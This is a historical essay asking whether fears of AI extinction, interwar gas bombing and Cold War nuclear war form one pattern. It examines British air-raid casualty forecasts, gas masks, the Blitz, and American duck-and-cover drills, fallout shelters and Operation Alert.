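# Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI: do technological existential risks form one historical pattern?

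## What would make these dangers one pattern

Since the First World War, scientists, politicians and writers have repeatedly warned that a new technology could destroy civilisation or the human species. They have said this of poison gas dropped from aircraft, nuclear weapons, engineered germs and, most recently, artificial intelligence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, published a one-sentence statement on the subject. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

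Somebody can sign that sentence without believing that AI works like a bomb or a virus, or that the three dangers are equally likely, because it only sets a priority. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. The press release made a bolder comparison. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, asked for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. He also said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

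Sceptics see a different pattern, in which earlier warnings came to nothing. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, traced alarm from chemical weapons after 1918 through nuclear war, the rise of Japan and China, and international terrorism to AI. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, called AI "the latest in a series of panics" and listed famine, overpopulation and peak oil as earlier ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) took the title of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* from Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about everybody dying in a nuclear war. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* cites as precedents the scribes who smashed early printing presses and the newspapers that warned of the dangers of radio.

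### Existential risk, global catastrophe and base rates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal but local, the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and a stolen car is personal and endurable.

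The US Congress chose a simpler definition, based on extinction alone. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, under an act of December 2022, an existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it is premature. Bostrom's wording also covers a case that the statute leaves out, in which people survive but can never recover what they lost.

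A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or breaks down civilisation, but from which recovery is possible. Bostrom would include a world war fought with conventional weapons in this category, and he denied that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be an existential risk. An all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union was one in his view, because its effects might have lasted long enough to be terminal. The distinction matters for any historical comparison because warnings differ in the outcome they describe, and a warning can be wrong about extinction but right about a catastrophe. British politicians between the wars mostly feared for European civilisation, while the signatories of 2023 warned of extinction.

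Both terms describe how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that people lose sight of this, and that almost any sacrifice then starts to look tolerable when weighed against extinction.

People often judge how likely an outcome is by looking at past cases. To estimate a 19-year-old driver's chance of crashing, an insurer checks what share of other 19-year-old drivers crashed last year. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. The share that crashed is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class.

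Choosing a reference class is fairly easy for drivers, but it is most of the dispute over technologies that might end civilisation, as the sceptics' own lists show. Mueller lists nuclear war as an alarm that came to nothing. Lewis, writing for CSIS, exempts nuclear weapons from his list as the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. The example of scribes and printing presses belongs to a class of fears about lost work. Each list gives a base rate close to zero, but the rates are for rather different things.

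### Three claims that people run together

When people compare AI to nuclear war or to past panics, they may be pointing to any of three similarities.

The pattern may lie in people's fears of these dangers. This is a claim about psychology and politics, and the evidence for it is in speeches, newspapers, novels and opinion polls. Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about extinction, found that such fears flare up when science, technology and geopolitics change quickly and die down once people have absorbed the change. His *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024) describes these episodes as elite panics, which prominent people create and spread at uncertain moments. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor writes that intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme.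 Some of them then loosen the assumptions and describe a vivid version that would happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat that version without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anybody having refuted the original argument.

Neither writer takes this as proof that the dangers were imaginary. People can panic in the same way about real and imagined dangers. Harper says Cold War nuclear fear rested on real threats, and Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, tells readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

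A second claim is that the dangers have similar mechanisms and causes. The evidence for this comes from physics, biology, computer science and the study of war. Few would reject the weak form of the claim, that the destructive power of technology grows over time and the worst possible accident or attack grows with it. Even the Palladium essay, which criticizes almost every specific prophecy, calls that observation sound. The strong form, that AI could do its damage by similar routes and that similar measures would restrain it, is far more contested. ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), from an American technology think tank, rejects the nuclear analogy because AI is not primarily a military technology. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary adds that AI is software built by private companies and that it spreads through open publication, whereas a bomb needs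 fissile material. These differences affect whether a few states or a great many people could cause the harm.

The third claim is that the outcomes of past cases predict the outcome of the next. It depends partly on the second claim, because past outcomes are informative only if whatever produced them is still at work. How informative they are also depends on the probabilities involved. If six warnings each carried an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance that none occurred would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. If each chance were 90 per cent, the probability of a clean record would be one in a million. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe but only weak evidence against cautious ones. The record is even harder to interpret for extinction, because only survivors can keep it.

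People on both sides tend to draw conclusions about danger from similarities between fears, without examining the mechanisms involved. Some argue that people were this frightened before and nothing happened, so nothing will happen this time. Others argue that AI is a real danger because experts now speak of it in the same terms as nuclear war, which was a real danger.

### What to ask of each case

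The same six questions, put to every case, make the cases comparable:

1. By what steps would the technology have killed people or broken down societies?
2. What evidence did those who gave the warning have at the time?
3. What did they forecast: how much harm, how probable, and by when?
4. What did governments, scientists and the public do about it?
5. What happened?
6. Who could have caused the harm?

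Asking how a danger would cause catastrophe often splits one fear into several. According to Landau-Taylor's account in Palladium, people first feared the blast of nuclear weapons, then, after 1950, worldwide fallout from "cobalt bombs", and in the 1980s a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sunlight. These are separate physical claims and may well deserve separate answers. Other warnings had hardly any mechanism to examine. In his 1932 book *Man and Metals*, T. A. Rickard feared that the misuse of metals in war would bring down civilisation, but he named no particular weapon.

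A comparison of these dangers has to separate the evidence available at the time from the outcome, because a false alarm may have been a reasonable warning when it was raised. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Hans Bethe had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. He argues that people have to act on what they know, so a danger they cannot yet exclude is a risk for them even if physics later rules it out.

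Some forecasts are much easier to refute than others. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Mueller complains that if everyone is still here in ten years, the people who said 10 per cent can announce that they were 90 per cent right. He has a point, but the same is true of any honest forecast of an unlikely event.

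The psychologist Philip Tetlock's usual remedy for vague forecasts is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that this method has limits when the event is human extinction. He describes a newer project, in which Tetlock takes part, that asks AI forecasters about harms from AI of increasing severity, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller harms, which may provide some information about the larger ones.

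The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- A false alarm is a warning whose harm could not have happened as described, even if nobody had acted. The burning atmosphere is the standard example.
- An averted harm was possible and did not happen because people acted on the warning. Further damage to the ozone layer is one, since manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying it.
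- A real harm of overestimated size did arrive, but smaller than the forecast. In the 1930s people foresaw the bombing of cities correctly and, as the Palladium essay notes, greatly overestimated its strategic effects.
- A danger still open has neither come about nor gone away. Nuclear war is one for as long as Russia and the United States keep large arsenals.

False alarms and averted harms are hard to tell apart afterwards, because in both cases nothing much happened. Telling them apart requires judging what would have happened if nobody had acted, and people who agree on every event can still disagree about that. For example, there are several explanations for the absence of a third world war. Hendrycks, in the Center for AI Safety release, credits cooperation. ITIF credits deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of a ruinous response. Mueller thinks the international system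 was much more stable than the alarmists believed. Near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe if one or a few things had gone differently, are some of the best evidence on this question, because they at least show that the harm was possible.

### Why the subject belongs to the twentieth century

Prophecies of the end of the world are very old, but according to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the idea that humans might die out while the universe carries on without them is only a few centuries old. Harper mentions a burst of talk about extinction in early nineteenth-century England, but new theories in geology and palaeontology prompted it, and machines had little to do with it.

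Industry alone did not produce the fear either. In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor looked for popular dread of technology in the age of railways and electric light and found almost none. Benjamin Franklin, watching the first balloons, hoped that air power might convince rulers of the folly of war. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.

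After 1918, the idea that humanity could destroy itself spread quickly. The war had killed on a scale that nobody alive had seen and had rapidly introduced new weapons, so it was easy to imagine worse to come. Landau-Taylor adds that the death toll per head was no worse than in the Napoleonic Wars or the Seven Years' War. He thinks this war had a different effect because many people had believed humanity was outgrowing such things. Winston Churchill wrote in 1924 that mankind now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". Fear of thinking machines dates from the same years. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, appeared in 1920. According to Harper, when it opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed a Japanese biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots as a safeguard.

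People feared that technology could destroy humanity before they had the means to do it. Bostrom finds no significant existential risk within human control before the middle of the twentieth century, and the first he considers actually grave is the build-up of American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. If he is right, Churchill was wrong about what the tools of 1924, chiefly the bomber and poison gas, could do.

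## Gas bombing and gas masks in Britain between the wars

Churchill's remark about extermination comes from "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", a magazine article of September 1924. His biographer Martin Gilbert thought that nothing else Churchill wrote at the time had as much impact (quoted in Freeman 2010, *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*). In *Thoughts and Adventures* (1932), where he reprinted the article, Churchill described the campaign the Allies had been preparing for 1919, with thousands of aeroplanes over German cities and new poison gases against which only a secret mask gave protection. The armistice came before the campaign could begin, but every war ministry kept its research. Churchill reasoned that each side would attack whole populations because whole populations now worked for the war, and that a nation that believed its survival was at stake would use any weapon it had.

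He also guessed at weapons that laboratories might develop: a bomb no bigger than an orange with the force of a thousand tons of explosive, pilotless aircraft steered by wireless, rays that stopped engines, and plague and anthrax bred for war. He was less definite about the outcome of a war. In one passage he wrote that mankind could exterminate itself. In another he wrote that an evenly matched war might ruin the world and greatly reduce the human race, while a one-sided war would enslave the loser.

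Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who still dominated the government, made the argument specifically about aircraft on 10 November 1932. In a speech published as *A Fear for the Future*, he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He said defenders would have to search sectors of often cloudy sky, measuring up to hundreds of cubic miles, for a few fast aeroplanes. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did. He had little faith in treaties. The Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, yet governments on the Continent were already teaching their people how to survive gas bombs. He said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through air power more than any other force.

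Baldwin had good technical reasons for pessimism. According to Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a talk by a historian of the British fear of bombing, observers could usually detect bombers only as they crossed the coast, about fifty miles from London. A First World War bomber took about half an hour to cover that distance, but by the late 1930s bombers took only about ten minutes. Fighters needed most of those ten minutes just to climb. Many people therefore expected a "knock-out blow", a huge surprise attack with explosives, fire bombs and gas that would break London and force Britain to surrender within days or weeks.

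### Fifty casualties per ton

Meanwhile, civil servants had to decide how many hospital beds and coffins the country would need. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, traced their forecast back to the early 1920s. It had three parts:

1. **Casualties per ton of bombs.** The Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, took the sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes made on London in 1917–18. The raids killed 270 people and injured 818, with an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Dividing 1,088 casualties by 21 gives 52, which the Air Staff rounded to fifty. They expected a third of the casualties to die.
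2. **Tons per day.** In 1924 the planners assumed 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours, falling to 50. By 1937 they expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. They assigned a third of these to France and made deductions for defences, bad weather and wear, which left 644 tons a day.
3. **Length of the attack.** In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which prepared the country for war, assumed sixty days when it considered compensation for the victims.

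The committee estimated that 600,000 people would be killed and 1,200,000 injured. At fifty casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days, which is close to the Air Staff's figure.

The evidence for the multiplier of fifty was weak, and Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* lists its faults. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, a rush to an air-raid shelter had caused another 28, and a disaster at a printing works had caused 123 more. The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, not 21. With that tonnage, and without the casualties from the shells and the rush, the ratio falls to about 38. The ratio would also have fallen during a long attack, as people left the city or took shelter. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still using the number but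 no longer knew where it had come from.

In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, so the Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. Better evidence arrived about the middle of 1939, when the Home Office received figures for Barcelona covering almost the whole war, which showed roughly 17 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs. These figures turned out to be an excellent guide to what would happen in London, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the departments concerned ever saw them.

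Even the official forecast was far less extreme than the speeches. It implied 600,000 deaths, about 1.3 per cent of a population of some 45 million. The figure covered high explosive alone, and planners thought they might have to add an unspecified number for gas and fire. For civilisation to end, the survivors would also have had to panic and stop working, and many officials assumed that they would. The Commissioner of Police wanted some 17,000 regular troops to control the expected flight from London. Eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might exceed physical ones by three to one, which on the official figures meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that the fear of collapse rested on anything but instinct.

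### Where the forecast went wrong

The Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941, killed between 40,000 and 43,000 civilians. That is about a fourteenth of the deaths forecast, and they occurred over eight months rather than two.

The total weight of bombs doesn't explain the difference. According to *Appendix 7* of the official history, about 57,000 metric tons fell on the United Kingdom in 1940 and 1941, well over the 36,000 that the forecast implied. But they fell more slowly than the planners had feared, and across the whole country. German figures in *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities* show about 13,650 tons aimed at London in major night raids up to mid-November 1940, or roughly 200 tons a night, a third of the expected pace. Much of it probably missed, since the British counted only 8,200 tons on the London region in all of 1940 and 1941,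 while the Germans recorded aiming 18,800 tons at it.

The casualty rate was also about a third of the forecast. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss estimated that a ton of high explosive in a large city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, a total of fifteen to twenty casualties. He considered the overestimate of this rate the chief error in the forecast. The worst night of the Blitz supports his view, because for once the Germans dropped as much as the planners had feared. On 10–11 May 1941, according to Historic England, over 500 aircraft dropped more than 700 tons of high explosive on London, as well as fire bombs. By the planners' multiplier, that tonnage would have caused 35,000 casualties, including nearly 12,000 deaths. The raid killed just over 1,300 people and seriously wounded more than 1,600.

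Titmuss thought the gap between predicted and actual deaths was far too wide for statistical errors like the false multiplier to explain alone. He credited the government's protective measures with preventing some of the deaths. People in shelters were less likely to be killed, and moving even a few miles from the centre of London greatly reduced the danger. Britain also had a year to prepare because Germany did not attack it at the outbreak of war.

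The expected panic did not come either. The Spectator (1950), reviewing the official history, reported that psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted and that officials had to coax people into leaving the cities. Planners had prepared for mass burials but had largely overlooked the people bombed out of their homes, who numbered about thirty-five for every civilian killed.

### Thirty-eight million gas masks

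The government had studied civil defence in secret since 1924 and opened the Air Raid Precautions Department in 1935. The Air Raid Precautions Act of 1937 required local authorities to draw up protection schemes. When the Home Secretary introduced the bill, he told the Commons that its main purpose was to "ensure the country against panic".

Defence against gas came first, partly because scientists had studied it for years, while the government had refused to pay for research into explosive and fire bombs. Titmuss also thought this emphasis made psychological sense, because people dreaded gas most and could do something about it themselves. *Preparing For The Worst* (Emmens, 2010) shows London schoolchildren learning to use gas masks as early as November 1934, long before American pupils practised for nuclear attack.

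By April 1938 factories had made 30 million masks and were adding half a million a week, according to a newspaper report, *Gas-Masks for Britons*. The government stored them for an emergency, which came that September when Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia. On 24 September the Home Office asked local authorities to start handing out masks, as *Keep Calm and Carry One* recounts, and people queued for fittings on what became known as "Gas Mask Sunday". There were not yet suitable masks for everybody. By the outbreak of war a year later, nearly everyone had one, 38 million in all, according to The National Archives' *War Gas*. Babies had a version that enclosed them. In 1941 officials instructed people caught in a gas attack to put on their masks, turn up their collars and open an umbrella if they had one.

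Grayzel (2022), in *Unveiling the Gas Mask*, records that pacifists and antimilitarists resisted the government's plans as it unveiled them. According to Airminded, some pacifists argued that such precautions were only a palliative and might even invite war by making Britain too confident of surviving one. They wanted disarmament, or at least the abolition of military aircraft. Their argument was weakest in 1938, when Britain could not have disarmed Germany whatever it did about masks. There is also little sign of the overconfidence they feared. Harold Macmillan, a backbench MP in the 1930s and later prime minister, wrote in 1966 that people in 1938 had thought of air warfare much as they now thought of nuclear war.

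### Why nobody dropped gas on Britain

Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas, but neither dropped it on the other's cities. The Geneva Protocol cannot be the main reason they held back. Italy had ratified it, but its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935–36. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Spain had dropped mustard gas on rebels in Morocco in the 1920s, before the treaty came into force. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, so its leaders plainly had no moral objection to gas itself. British leaders' objections also had limits. Commanders planned to use gas against an invasion in 1940, and in 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using it on German cities, but they advised against it.

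None of these victims could retaliate with gas, and few had any protection against it. Mutual fear of retaliation explains this pattern much better than law or conscience does. But Britain and Germany also feared retaliation with high explosive, and from 1940 they bombed each other's cities with it anyway, so something besides fear of retaliation must have helped keep them from using gas.

The most likely additional reason gas was not used is that it offered too little military advantage. It drifts with the wind, and mustard gas contaminates ground that an army may want to cross. Every ton of gas also takes the place of a ton of explosive, which wrecks houses and factories whether or not people have masks. The Air Raid Precautions Department assumed in 1938 that gas might make up a quarter of the bomb load, but it called the use of gas "problematical" and expected explosives to replace it.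 Masks would have made gas even less useful, though nobody can say how much they contributed. They did not protect the skin, and *Poison Gas in World War II*, a page on an amateur history site, notes that their designers made them for the gases of the previous war and did not know about the nerve gases Germany was developing.

### False alarm, averted harm or early warning?

Ordinary bombing did real harm, but less than forecast. A gas attack on Britain looks more like a harm that was averted, because Germany had the means to carry one out, and Britain's masks and threat to retaliate gave Germany reasons not to. It is unknown how much harm was averted, because the forecasts about gas were never tested in the war.

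The prediction that bombers would end European civilisation comes closest to a false alarm. The Allies later dropped well over a million tons of bombs on Germany, around thirty times what the British forecast of 1937 implied, and killed several hundred thousand civilians. German society kept functioning, though poorly, until the Allied armies arrived. Germans had shelters too, so this does not show what would have happened if nobody had taken precautions. Still, the much smaller air forces of the 1930s probably could not have done what Baldwin predicted.

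Fear of bombing drove the search for a better defence. British researchers arrived at radar while investigating a supposed death ray, and by 1939 it gave fighters 30 to 40 minutes' warning, according to Airminded. Bombers no longer always got through by day. But the fear may also have weakened Britain's resistance to Hitler. Churchill later recalled that ministers in 1938 had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with him, so an inflated casualty estimate may have made them readier to give way over Czechoslovakia.

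Only a few governments could have carried out such an attack, which made it a concentrated risk. Baldwin saw that even if every country scrapped its air force, airliners could serve as bombers. Disarmament would therefore also require some control over civil aviation, and nobody had worked out how to do that.

Churchill's forecast of a bomb the size of an orange is the hardest part of the case to judge. In August 1945 one American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb, roughly fifteen times as powerful as the one he had imagined. The bomb weighed several tons, but his publisher remarked in 1947 that the forecast "no longer need[ed] justification". The pilotless aircraft he predicted had also arrived, as the German flying bombs of 1944, but the rays that would stop engines had not. Whatever he got wrong about the weapons of 1924, he was right that science would soon produce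 one able to destroy a city at a stroke. The National Churchill Museum's *Churchill and the “Flying Peril,” 1913-1955* records that in Zurich in September 1946 he again warned of the end of civilisation, this time through a war in which several nations had the atomic bomb.

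## Drills against nuclear attack in the Cold War

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American cities had not been bombed in the Second World War, but an enemy would soon be able to destroy them. Over the next decade, the United States government taught people first to drop to the ground during a nuclear attack, then to drive out of the cities before an attack came, and finally to shelter from radioactive dust.

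New York City's schools began drills in the autumn of 1950 and required pupils to wear identification tags, according to Pace University. A nine-minute film for schools, *Duck and Cover*, followed in January 1952. In it, a cartoon turtle called Bert pulls into his shell when a monkey dangles a lit explosive beside him. Real children then show how to crawl under a desk or crouch against a wall when they see the flash of a bomb. The Library of Congress says that millions of schoolchildren saw the film in the 1950s.

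In 1952 the new Federal Civil Defense Administration sent Alert America, a travelling show for adults, around the country for nine months. Its three convoys of ten trucks and trailers carried films, models and dioramas of an atomic attack. Guy Oakes (1993) records in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* that 1.1 million people in some seventy cities saw the show. The agency wanted 15 to 20 million civil defence volunteers, so it would have fallen far short even if every visitor had signed up.

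In March 1953 and May 1955 the agency also built model towns at the Nevada test site, furnished them, filled them with mannequins and invited television crews to film atomic explosions wrecking them. Officials called them Survival Towns and hoped to show that prepared households could survive. *Doom Town, Nevada Test Site, and the Popular Imagination of Atomic Disaster* (2023), titled after the towns' nickname, argues that the pictures of ruined houses and broken mannequin families frightened viewers instead.

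### What ducking protects against

The advice to shelter under a desk was meant for people some way from the explosion, and it was sensible for them.

The light, heat and initial radiation from a nuclear explosion arrive almost at once, but the blast comes later. Beyond a few miles, it travels about a mile every five seconds, according to *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, the current handbook of FEMA, the American disaster agency. Someone two miles away therefore has several seconds after the flash to get down. A person lying flat is less likely to be thrown about, and a table or an inside wall stops some of the flying glass. The heat lasts for a few seconds, so anything that casts a shadow can reduce flash burns, and far enough away even cotton cloth is often enough. Ducking protects much less against the initial radiation, but that causes few casualties beyond about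 a mile.

*Survival Under Atomic Attack* (1951), a National Security Resources Board booklet for householders, attributed slightly over half of the deaths and injuries at Hiroshima and Nagasaki to blast, nearly a third to heat and about 15 per cent to radiation. The Board also published the odds of being killed by a bomb of about 20 kilotons (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT) that exploded in the air without warning. The last column below adds each ring's share of the area of a two-mile circle.

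| Distance from the explosion | Chance of being killed | Share of the area within two miles |
|---|---|---|
| Under ½ mile | about 90% | 6% |
| ½ to 1 mile | 50% | 19% |
| 1 to 1½ miles | 15% | 31% |
| 1½ to 2 miles | 2–3% | 44% |

If people were spread evenly over the circle, about one in five would die. Three-quarters of the people would be more than a mile from the explosion. Most of them would live but many would be hurt, and lying down might well prevent those injuries. Cities are usually more crowded in the middle, so the real death rate would probably be higher.

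FEMA's planners draw similar rings for a 10-kiloton bomb exploded at ground level. They expect very few people to survive within half a mile, and most wooden houses to be destroyed between half a mile and one mile. Between one and three miles, flying glass becomes a main cause of injury. This outer ring covers eight times the area of the two inner ones combined. FEMA still advises people to take cover when they see the flash, and expects many to avoid injury by doing so.

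A meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 provided an accidental test of the advice in *Duck and Cover*. About a thousand people were hurt, most of them by glass, because a bright flash draws people to the window. One teacher ordered her 44 pupils under their desks, and none of them was cut. She stayed standing, and the glass severed a tendon in her arm. One classroom proves little about nuclear war, but the desks protected the pupils from glass, as the film's makers intended.

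### Fifty times the power

The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure therefore grows only with the cube root of its yield, or explosive power. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard American reference work, gives the rule as

d = d₁ × W^(1/3)

where d₁ is the distance for a one-kiloton bomb and W is the yield in kilotons. A bomb with fifty times the yield reaches about 3.7 times as far. Area grows with the square of distance, so it devastates about 13.6 times the area. If a one-megaton bomb (a million tons of TNT) replaces the 20-kiloton bomb of 1951, heavy damage extends to about 7.4 miles instead of 2, and covers some 170 square miles instead of 13.

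Civil defence officials at the National Security Resources Board correctly told readers that a bomb 100 times as powerful would reach only a little more than 4½ times as far. The Board meant this to be reassuring, and didn't mention that the affected area would be more than 21 times as large. It also dismissed talk of "imaginary weapons a hundred or a thousand times as powerful", but in November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful.

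Later advice was franker. According to the Office of Civil Defense's *Survive Nuclear Attack* (1959), a 20-megaton explosion on the ground can kill most people within five miles, an area of about 80 square miles. The 1951 booklet gave a half-mile radius of nearly certain death for a bomb a thousandth as powerful. Blast radius grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful has about 10 times the radius. The two figures therefore roughly agree, although one is for an explosion in the air and the other for one on the ground.

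Ducking still makes sense at the edge of a larger explosion, because the outer ring of lighter damage also grows and the blast takes longer to reach it. But a 20-kiloton bomb leaves much of a large city standing, with fire engines, hospitals and people who can dig out survivors, while a megaton bomb may leave very little of this. Someone who escapes the flying glass may then face a spreading fire with no water and no doctor. Burns also make up more of the danger, because the range of the heat grows faster with yield than the range of the blast.

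Nuclear explosions also produce fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and several times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On land, the fallout would have killed nearly everyone in the open over an area about the size of New Jersey, according to a New York Times report quoted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955*. Three years before the test, officials were telling people to stay indoors for an hour after a ground burst, or perhaps three or four.

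### From evacuation to fallout shelters

The government had considered shelters that could withstand a blast, but Congress and the White House thought them far too expensive, and bigger bombs would soon have made them useless. In 1953 officials turned to evacuation, which was cheaper because city dwellers would drive themselves out, according to the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower*. Val Peterson, the head of the Civil Defense Administration, accepted that some of them might die on the way, but he thought that was better than leaving millions to be killed where they were.

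In 1955 a committee advising New York's mayor worked out how many people could leave the danger zones with an hour's warning. Trains, subways and ferries could take a million. Another four million would need the roads, and in the likely confusion the 200 outbound lanes might carry only a million of them. The other three million would have to walk.

Long-range missiles then threatened to cut the warning time to minutes. Fallout made evacuation riskier still, because people stuck in traffic would have little protection from radioactive dust. By the late 1950s officials were recommending fallout shelters for people beyond the reach of blast and heat. Such a shelter only needs enough earth or concrete to shield its occupants while the radiation dies away. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. It is a tenth of its one-hour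 level after seven hours, about a hundredth after two days, and about a thousandth after two weeks.

Eisenhower refused to pay for public shelters. Cost estimates ran from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and he feared that a national shelter system would help turn the country into a "garrison state", run along military lines. In 1958 his administration ruled out a large federal building programme and instead gave householders designs and encouraged them to build their own shelters. Late in 1961 the Kennedy administration began to survey existing buildings and mark those that could serve as communal shelters. Public instructions, such as the Office of Civilian Defense's *Fallout Protection* (1961), now covered shelter supplies and first aid as well as shelters.

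### Operation Alert

Every year from 1954 to 1961, the government held Operation Alert, a nationwide nuclear attack drill in which imaginary bombs hit dozens of cities. When the sirens sounded, people in the target areas had to take cover for about fifteen minutes while officials practised their duties.

The exercise of June 1955 was the first in which the government left Washington. Some 15,000 federal employees were to set up an emergency administration at secret sites. According to a press report, *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), most of the capital's 227,000 government workers would leave their offices for a few minutes and then return to work. President Eisenhower left the White House by car just after noon on 15 June. He signed a proclamation of emergency on the road, broadcast to the nation from a relocation centre and, after meeting senior officials, went to his own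 secret site. Congress did not yet have a secret site and continued its normal business.

Oakes gives estimated casualties of 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. The figures that reached newspapers on the first night were lower, at 5 million dead, almost as many injured and 10 million homeless. Even the higher death toll was about 5 per cent of a population of 165 million, although that is nearly four times the share British planners had forecast in 1937.

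The public took the exercise less seriously than the planners did. Most New Yorkers went indoors, but the 17,000 spectators at Yankee Stadium stayed in their seats and waited for the baseball to resume. In Philadelphia most drivers and pedestrians kept going. Peoria's civil defence director wouldn't ask his volunteers to take a day off work to "run around with arm bands on". A deputy director in Washington lost his job after calling the exercise a show.

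### Were the drills meant to save lives?

Oakes thinks the drills' main purpose was political. By 1950 the United States relied on deterrence, which required the Soviet Union to believe that Americans were willing to fight a nuclear war. Americans therefore had to accept the risk of such a war, and Oakes argues that they would do so only if they expected to survive and return to something like normal life. Civil defence gave them reason to expect this by presenting a nuclear attack as a very large management problem.

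His best example is Project East River, a study the government commissioned in 1951 from Associated Universities, a research group sponsored by Harvard, MIT and other universities. Its report warned that an attack would do far more damage than the public, or even many officials, realised. It proposed dividing the problem into smaller and smaller parts until each was small enough for somebody to handle. By 1956 this way of thinking had spread well beyond the government. On the first day of that year's exercise, George Meany, the head of the American trade union federation, telegraphed Eisenhower to offer teams of skilled workers for the bombed areas and promised that no strikes would interfere with civil defence.

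Oakes argues that the method ignores how the parts depend on each other. Officials told survivors to wash off radioactive dust in the shower, but a shower needs a working water supply, which needs power, open roads and staff willing to leave their families and come to work. Oakes concludes that civil defence is possible only where it is unnecessary.

Eisenhower came to a similar view in private. Two days after the mock attack of 1955, he told his cabinet that "all the ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work". In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a study of a hypothetical Soviet attack in which 65 per cent of the population needed medical care and most of the injured got none. A month's warning made little difference to the projected losses. The exercises nevertheless went on for another five years.

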